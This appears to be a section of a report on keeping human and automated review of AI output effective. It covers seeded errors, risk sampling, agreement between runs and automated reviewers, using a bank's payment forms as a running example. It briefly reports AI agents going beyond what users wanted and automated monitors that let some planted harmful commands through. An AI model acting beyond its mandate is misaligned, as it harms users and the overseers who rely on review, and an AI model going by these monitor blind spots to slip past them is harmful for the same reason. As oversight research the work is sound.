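The experiments on automation bias gave no reason to expect this. Radiologists and other professionals do follow wrong advice in them, but the experiments are short and the participants have no established routine to return to. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted another risk tool, argues that researchers often assume without evidence that officials rely on such tools uncritically. Given the experimental results, that criticism is too broad.

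Kentucky's judges had been setting bail for years, and they could ignore the score without consequences for themselves and decide as they always had. For someone at the bank who reviews completed payment forms, approving is easier, because rejecting the system's work means redoing it by hand. The judges may keep to their old habits, and the bank employee may accept the system's answer, simply because doing so takes less effort.

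It isn't clear that the judges were wrong. Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial also rose after the law took effect, so some judges may have had reason to become more cautious. But the judges also saw a one-sided selection of mistakes, because people hear about it when a released defendant commits a crime, while nobody finds out that a detained defendant would have come to court without trouble. This feedback would push judges toward caution even if the tool's scores were accurate.

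### Which way a routine moves

The visibility of a failure seems to matter most in whether a workplace tightens its rules. Shoppers notice within minutes when a retail site stops taking orders, and the incident appears in the company's records whether or not anyone wants it there. A wrong statement in a patient's notes can go unnoticed for years. If AI output that nobody checked properly caused both, the retailer is much more likely than the healthcare provider to make its checks stricter. The size of the failure may matter less. Amazon says the December outage had little impact, but that the company added peer review anyway.

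Quick feedback helps people connect a failure with the decision that caused it. Clinicians at Penda Health left fewer red warnings unresolved after managers sped up the tool and began following up with them. Bank analysts who close money-laundering alerts seldom get such feedback, so they have little reason to change.

Someone must also have the authority and the time to act. Thiokol's engineers saw the danger the night before but couldn't stop the launch. A bank employee with 90 seconds per form may know which check has lapsed but have no way to restore it. A senior vice president who can call a meeting of engineers and slow their releases is much better able to act.

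These patterns come from a handful of cases that are well known partly because something dramatic happened, so the problem of hindsight applies here too. Still, they suggest which of the bank's rules will hold. If €40,000 goes to a fraudster, the real supplier will complain within weeks, and the bank will probably insist on phone calls again. If the AI system files invoices under the wrong tax code, the error may not surface until an audit two years later. By then, the employee who stopped checking tax codes may have moved to another department, and a new recruit may not know that anyone used to check them.

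## Methods that keep review effective, and the evidence for them

The bank can find out before the next audit whether anyone still checks the tax codes. It can put a few wrong codes among this week's invoices and count how many the employee catches. Airports test their baggage screeners in much the same way, and their records show what such tests can measure. Researchers and companies have tried or proposed several other ways to keep review effective.

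### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known flaw that someone places among real items to test whether reviewers catch it. Many airports use software called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1 to 4 percent of bags. Screeners who suspect a threat press a button and learn at once whether the software added the item. If it did, they examine the image again without it.

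The bank could copy this by changing one digit of the account number on forms that someone has already verified. It would need a reliable way to stop any altered form that the employee approves, or the test would send money to the wrong account.

Because the bank knows how many flaws it planted, it can calculate the employee's catch rate, but the estimate is rough if it planted only a few. Suppose the employee catches 4 of 10. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 17 to 69 percent, which is too wide to show whether the employee catches most flaws. Catching 40 of 100 narrows the interval to about 31 to 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 percent, the bank would need about 80 planted flaws before the fall and 80 after it.

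An employee who reviews 60 forms a day, 3 percent of them seeded, would take about 11 weeks to see 100 seeded forms. Eight employees would together see 100 in seven working days. The bank can therefore track its team's catch rate monthly, but it can't judge individuals nearly as often.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million seeded images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance rather than chance. In the earlier years, about 100 seeds per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357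 seeds per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any screener saw.

The number rose because average scores approached the maximum, leaving smaller differences between screeners to measure. Screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognize the stored pictures, and the study's results can't show which.

Screeners who did well on seeds also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But they found only 79 percent of those items, a lower rate than for the seeds. Seeds are therefore better for comparing screeners or tracking changes in performance than for estimating the share of real threats that screeners stop.

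One likely reason for the gap is that many seeds look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 seeded images. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained visible artifacts or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. At the bank, a randomly changed digit may also be easier to notice than a real AI mistake, such as entering a different supplier's valid account number. The system's own past mistakes would therefore make better seeds.

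Airports also hope that seeding will improve detection, by making threats less rare and by giving screeners feedback, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that seeding can measure detection. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so adding targets may help somewhat. But the laboratory studies it describes found poor detection when 2 percent of images contained a target, and the airport's seeds appeared in only 2.9 percent of bags.

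There is little evidence on how well people oversee AI agents at the companies that build them. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that these companies have tested their AI monitors with planted flaws, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. The paper proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting the share that both the monitors and the reviewers miss. Such a test would probably still overstate how well the reviewers perform, since people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

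### Sampling by risk

A factory that receives 5,000 bolts can check them by acceptance sampling. Inspectors measure a random sample and accept the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects.

Suppose the bank rechecks 50 of each month's 5,000 approved forms and accepts the month if at most one is wrong. If 1 percent of the approved forms are wrong, the month will pass about 91 percent of the time. If 5 percent are wrong, it will pass 28 percent of the time, and if 10 percent are wrong, 3 percent. A stricter limit would accept fewer bad months but also reject more good ones. These figures assume that the reviewer finds every error in the sample. If the reviewer finds only 80 percent of them, a month with 5 percent wrong will pass 40 percent of the time instead of 28.

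The size of the batch barely matters here because the sample estimates the error rate, so the bank would learn nearly as much about 50,000 forms from a sample of 50. A long report is different if one or two false claims can make it dangerous even when the rest are true.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what happens when a reviewer checks only some of the claims in an AI-generated text. If two of its *n* claims are false and the reviewer checks five at random, the chance of missing both is:

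(*n* − 5)(*n* − 6) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

A reviewer who checks 5 randomly chosen claims will pass a text containing two false claims 22 percent of the time if it has 10 claims in total, and 88 percent of the time if it has 80. If half of all texts are sound and the other half contain two false claims each, the reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, for a pass to mean at least an 80 percent chance that the text is sound. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the formula for these pass rates on texts they had assembled from claims with known answers. They assumed a checker who makes no mistakes, so real reviewers would do worse. The easiest remedy may be to ask for shorter reports.

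Reviewers can also spend more time where errors are likelier or more harmful. The bank might recheck every payment to a new supplier and a random 2 percent of the rest. Without the random checks, it would never learn that payments it considered safe had become unsafe. It also has to weight the results, because it checks the two groups at different rates. If 10 of 200 payments to new suppliers are wrong, and the employee finds one error among 96 of the other 4,800, that one error represents about 50. The bank's best estimate is then 60 errors in 5,000 payments, or 1.2 percent. Dividing the 11 errors found by the 296 payments checked would give 3.7 percent.

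Average accuracy can hide the categories that most need review. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a language-model pipeline that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. The auditing software learned to pick more cases from the weak categories and needed fewer checks to show that the pipeline fell short. The strongest evidence for sorting work by risk comes from the MASAI trial, which used a risk score to decide which mammograms got a second reader, although that system was not a language model.

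*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that no method for choosing the number of human reviews is widely used. It shows that AI ratings can reduce the number needed for a given precision, even if they agree only modestly with people's ratings.

Workplaces can also send people the cases about which the AI system is least confident. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. Reaching 76 percent accuracy required people to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, a difference in staffing that a buyer comparing accuracy alone would have missed.

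However, the method assumes a certain accuracy rate for the human reviewers. If they are right less often than that, the firm will have to send them more cases or miss its target. A firm should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy before using the method, for instance by planting known errors in the work they check.

### Disagreement between runs

Variation between runs can show which outputs need a closer look. The bank could process each email three times, let the form go forward if all three runs produce the same account number and decision, and otherwise send it to an employee. It shouldn't compare the wording, because *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) found that repeated runs of a system that answers questions from a company's documents usually gave the same answer in different words.

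Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how well agreement between runs works as a filter. Four models, all since superseded, answered 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents, with ten runs per question. The table shows the results of answering only when three runs agree. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of a model's errors on which all three runs were wrong together.

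| Model | Correct in one run | All three runs agree | Correct when they agree | Errors that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 62% |

The filter helped a lot with three of the models but hardly at all with Gemini. Some of the errors in the last column may actually be correct answers, because Mehta's automatic scoring sometimes rejected a correct name written in a slightly different form. Taking the majority answer of the three runs, without human review, improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

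Agreement between runs was still a better warning of wrong answers than the models' stated confidence. Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The chance that a wrong answer would get a lower rating than a right one was between 48 and 55 percent, about the same as a coin toss. The chance that it would show less agreement between runs was between 65 and 74 percent.

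The filter can't catch an error that recurs on every run. Suppose the bank's system gets 50 forms in 1,000 wrong, and 60 percent of those errors, or 30 forms, come out the same every time. Disagreement between runs can then reveal at most the other 20. If each of those 20 has an even chance of repeating the same mistake on each further run, two extra runs will expose only about 15. A bank that treated agreement as proof would release the remaining 35 incorrect forms with more confidence than before.

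*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared small and large versions of two model families. The larger versions made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many that recurred every time. A method that uses disagreement to detect errors did no better than chance at finding the recurring ones. The models are old, but if the pattern holds for current ones, reruns will expose a smaller share of errors as models improve.

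Human review and repeated runs can work well together. In Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, five copies of a model, each assigned a different persona, screened over 2,200 clinical trials for a review of lung cancer treatments. The copies could revise their answers after seeing questions about their disagreements, and a person settled the flagged cases. One DeepSeek model found 58.3 percent of the eligible trials when working alone and 92.6 percent under this arrangement. The other two models tested missed fewer trials when working alone. The study changed several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to disagreement alone.

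Three runs cost three times as much as one, but Mehta puts the total at only 3 to 15 cents per question. The larger burden is the time people spend on review. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a person would have had to review 38 percent of the questions, and a single run would have answered about seven in ten of those correctly.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Someone who approves 300 single steps a day can give each one only a few seconds, but might have time to read ten plans properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together so the reviewer can see how they fit.

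The paper proposes both but does not test them. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts, but nobody counted how many bad plans they approved.

Plan approval fails when the agent does something the plan didn't mention. Batch review has the problem Bańka and Chudziak describe, since a reviewer who looks at five changes out of 80 will usually miss the two bad ones. It also comes too late to stop an irreversible action. The bank could let its system prepare a day's forms as a batch, but it should still hold each payment to a new supplier until someone has made the phone call.

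### Judgment before advice

The second employee could read the customer's email and type in the account number before seeing the AI system's form. Software would then compare the two numbers, and the employee would investigate any difference. This removes the temptation to agree with a plausible-looking form and leaves a record of the employee's initial answer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes that people reviewing an AI agent's work form their own judgment before seeing its suggestion. Older evidence from medicine is mixed. Radiologists did much worse when they saw a wrong suggested rating, which is a reason to delay the suggestion. But radiologists using early mammography software usually read the images before seeing its results, and the software brought no clear improvement. Reviewers who have formed a judgment can still abandon it when the software's result differs,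 or feel reassured when the software finds nothing.

The method also takes the most effort on tasks where AI saves the most work. Typing an account number takes seconds, but writing a loan report before reading the AI system's draft would defeat the purpose of having the draft. Reviewers could save time by only writing down what to check before they open the draft. This might reduce the generic checks that Dissanayake and colleagues observed, which couldn't have exposed the defect, but their study didn't test this approach. Users may also resist the method, because early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

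### Rotating reviewers

Under an EU rule quoted in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), airport screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then do something else for at least ten. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners rotated among four checkpoint positions.

Rotation is meant to counter the decline in attention within a session. It is plausible because the 1993 flight-simulator experiment and Anthropic's test of approval prompts both suggest such a decline, but neither included rotation. A legal limit on screening time also doesn't show that the same limit suits people who review payments or code.

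If reviewers spend ten minutes of every 30 away from review, a firm needs 50% more reviewers to cover the same hours. The loss is smaller if they have other useful work to do in that time, as they do at a checkpoint. But a programmer who stops halfway through reviewing a complicated change may need most of the next session to remember how it works. Rotation also doesn't help reviewers catch errors that are too rare for them to expect, or give them more time per form when a quota allows 90 seconds.

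A slower form of rotation moves people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, so they keep the skill to judge the output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes this too. The colonoscopy studies give some reason to try it, but they didn't test it.

### A second system as reviewer

An automated reviewer doesn't get bored and can examine every action. Its main weakness is that it may miss the same errors as the system it checks.

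Using a different model should help. Tan and colleagues found that a second model, from another developer, consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions that the first model got wrong in the same way every time. Other research is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer and when they are individually more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same provider. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of automated judge made errors in the same places.

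These results needn't conflict, because Tan and colleagues used small, older models and counted only errors that both models repeated on every run. More accurate current models probably have more errors in common. When judges share errors, adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the judges are about as useful as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so ten judges with an average correlation of 0.3 are less useful than three independent judges.

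An automated reviewer can also vary from run to run. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three runs of one AI evaluator agreed on 76.3 percent of cases. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe running the automated reviewer in the coding tool Cursor repeatedly on the same case. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the rules were usually unclear, so they tightened them. The reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, and about 7 percent of chats lead to an interruption for the user. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

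The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the planted commands in the test where most human testers approved them. An earlier version did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

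The same reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. A fast filter flags actions, and a slower second stage checks only those. The filter alone missed only 6.6 percent of real mistakes but wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, enough to interrupt people constantly. Adding the second stage meant missing more mistakes, which Anthropic accepted in order to have far fewer false alarms.

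Automated checks can add to reviewers' work by raising false alarms. Li and colleagues had two reviewers examine 60 statements by AI agents that an automated check had flagged as unsupported. One reviewer agreed with 32 of the flags and the other with 30. Both agreed with the check on all 60 sampled statements that it had passed, so its approvals were more reliable than its warnings.

Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, though less firmly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4 percent of those under auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. More false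 alarms among auto mode's flagged sessions would also lower its percentage without making it safer.

Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but objects that 11 percent of the planted commands would still have got through. At that rate, if a company's agents attempted 200 such commands a year, about 22 would run. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. The bank can similarly let its AI system prepare payments but never release them, which limits the damage from errors that every reviewer misses.

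An automated reviewer can also check people's work, as at Penda Health, but someone still has to act on what it finds.

### The methods compared

| Method | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Nobody knows the catch rate | Strong as a measurement in airport screening; weaker as a way to improve detection | Making realistic seeds and keeping them out of real use |
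| Sampling by risk | Too much output to check everything | Well-established mathematics; a large trial in breast screening; small tests with language models | Expert time for rechecking, including some low-risk items |
| Disagreement between runs | Errors that vary from run to run | Helped with three of four models in Mehta's test; can't find errors that recur every time | Extra runs, and human review of many correct answers |
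| Approving plans or batches | Fatigue from constant small approvals | A proposal; users reject plans more often, but the catch rate is unknown | Errors in single steps get less attention |
| Judgment before advice | Agreeing with whatever the system suggests | A proposal for AI agents; mixed evidence from radiology | The reviewer repeats part of the work |
| Rotating reviewers | Attention that fades during a session | Required in EU airport screening; a proposal for AI review | More reviewers, and time lost in handovers |
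| Automated reviewer | Human inattention and lack of time | Blocked 89 percent of planted commands; missed 17 percent of 52 real mistakes in an earlier version | Shared blind spots, false alarms and repeated testing |
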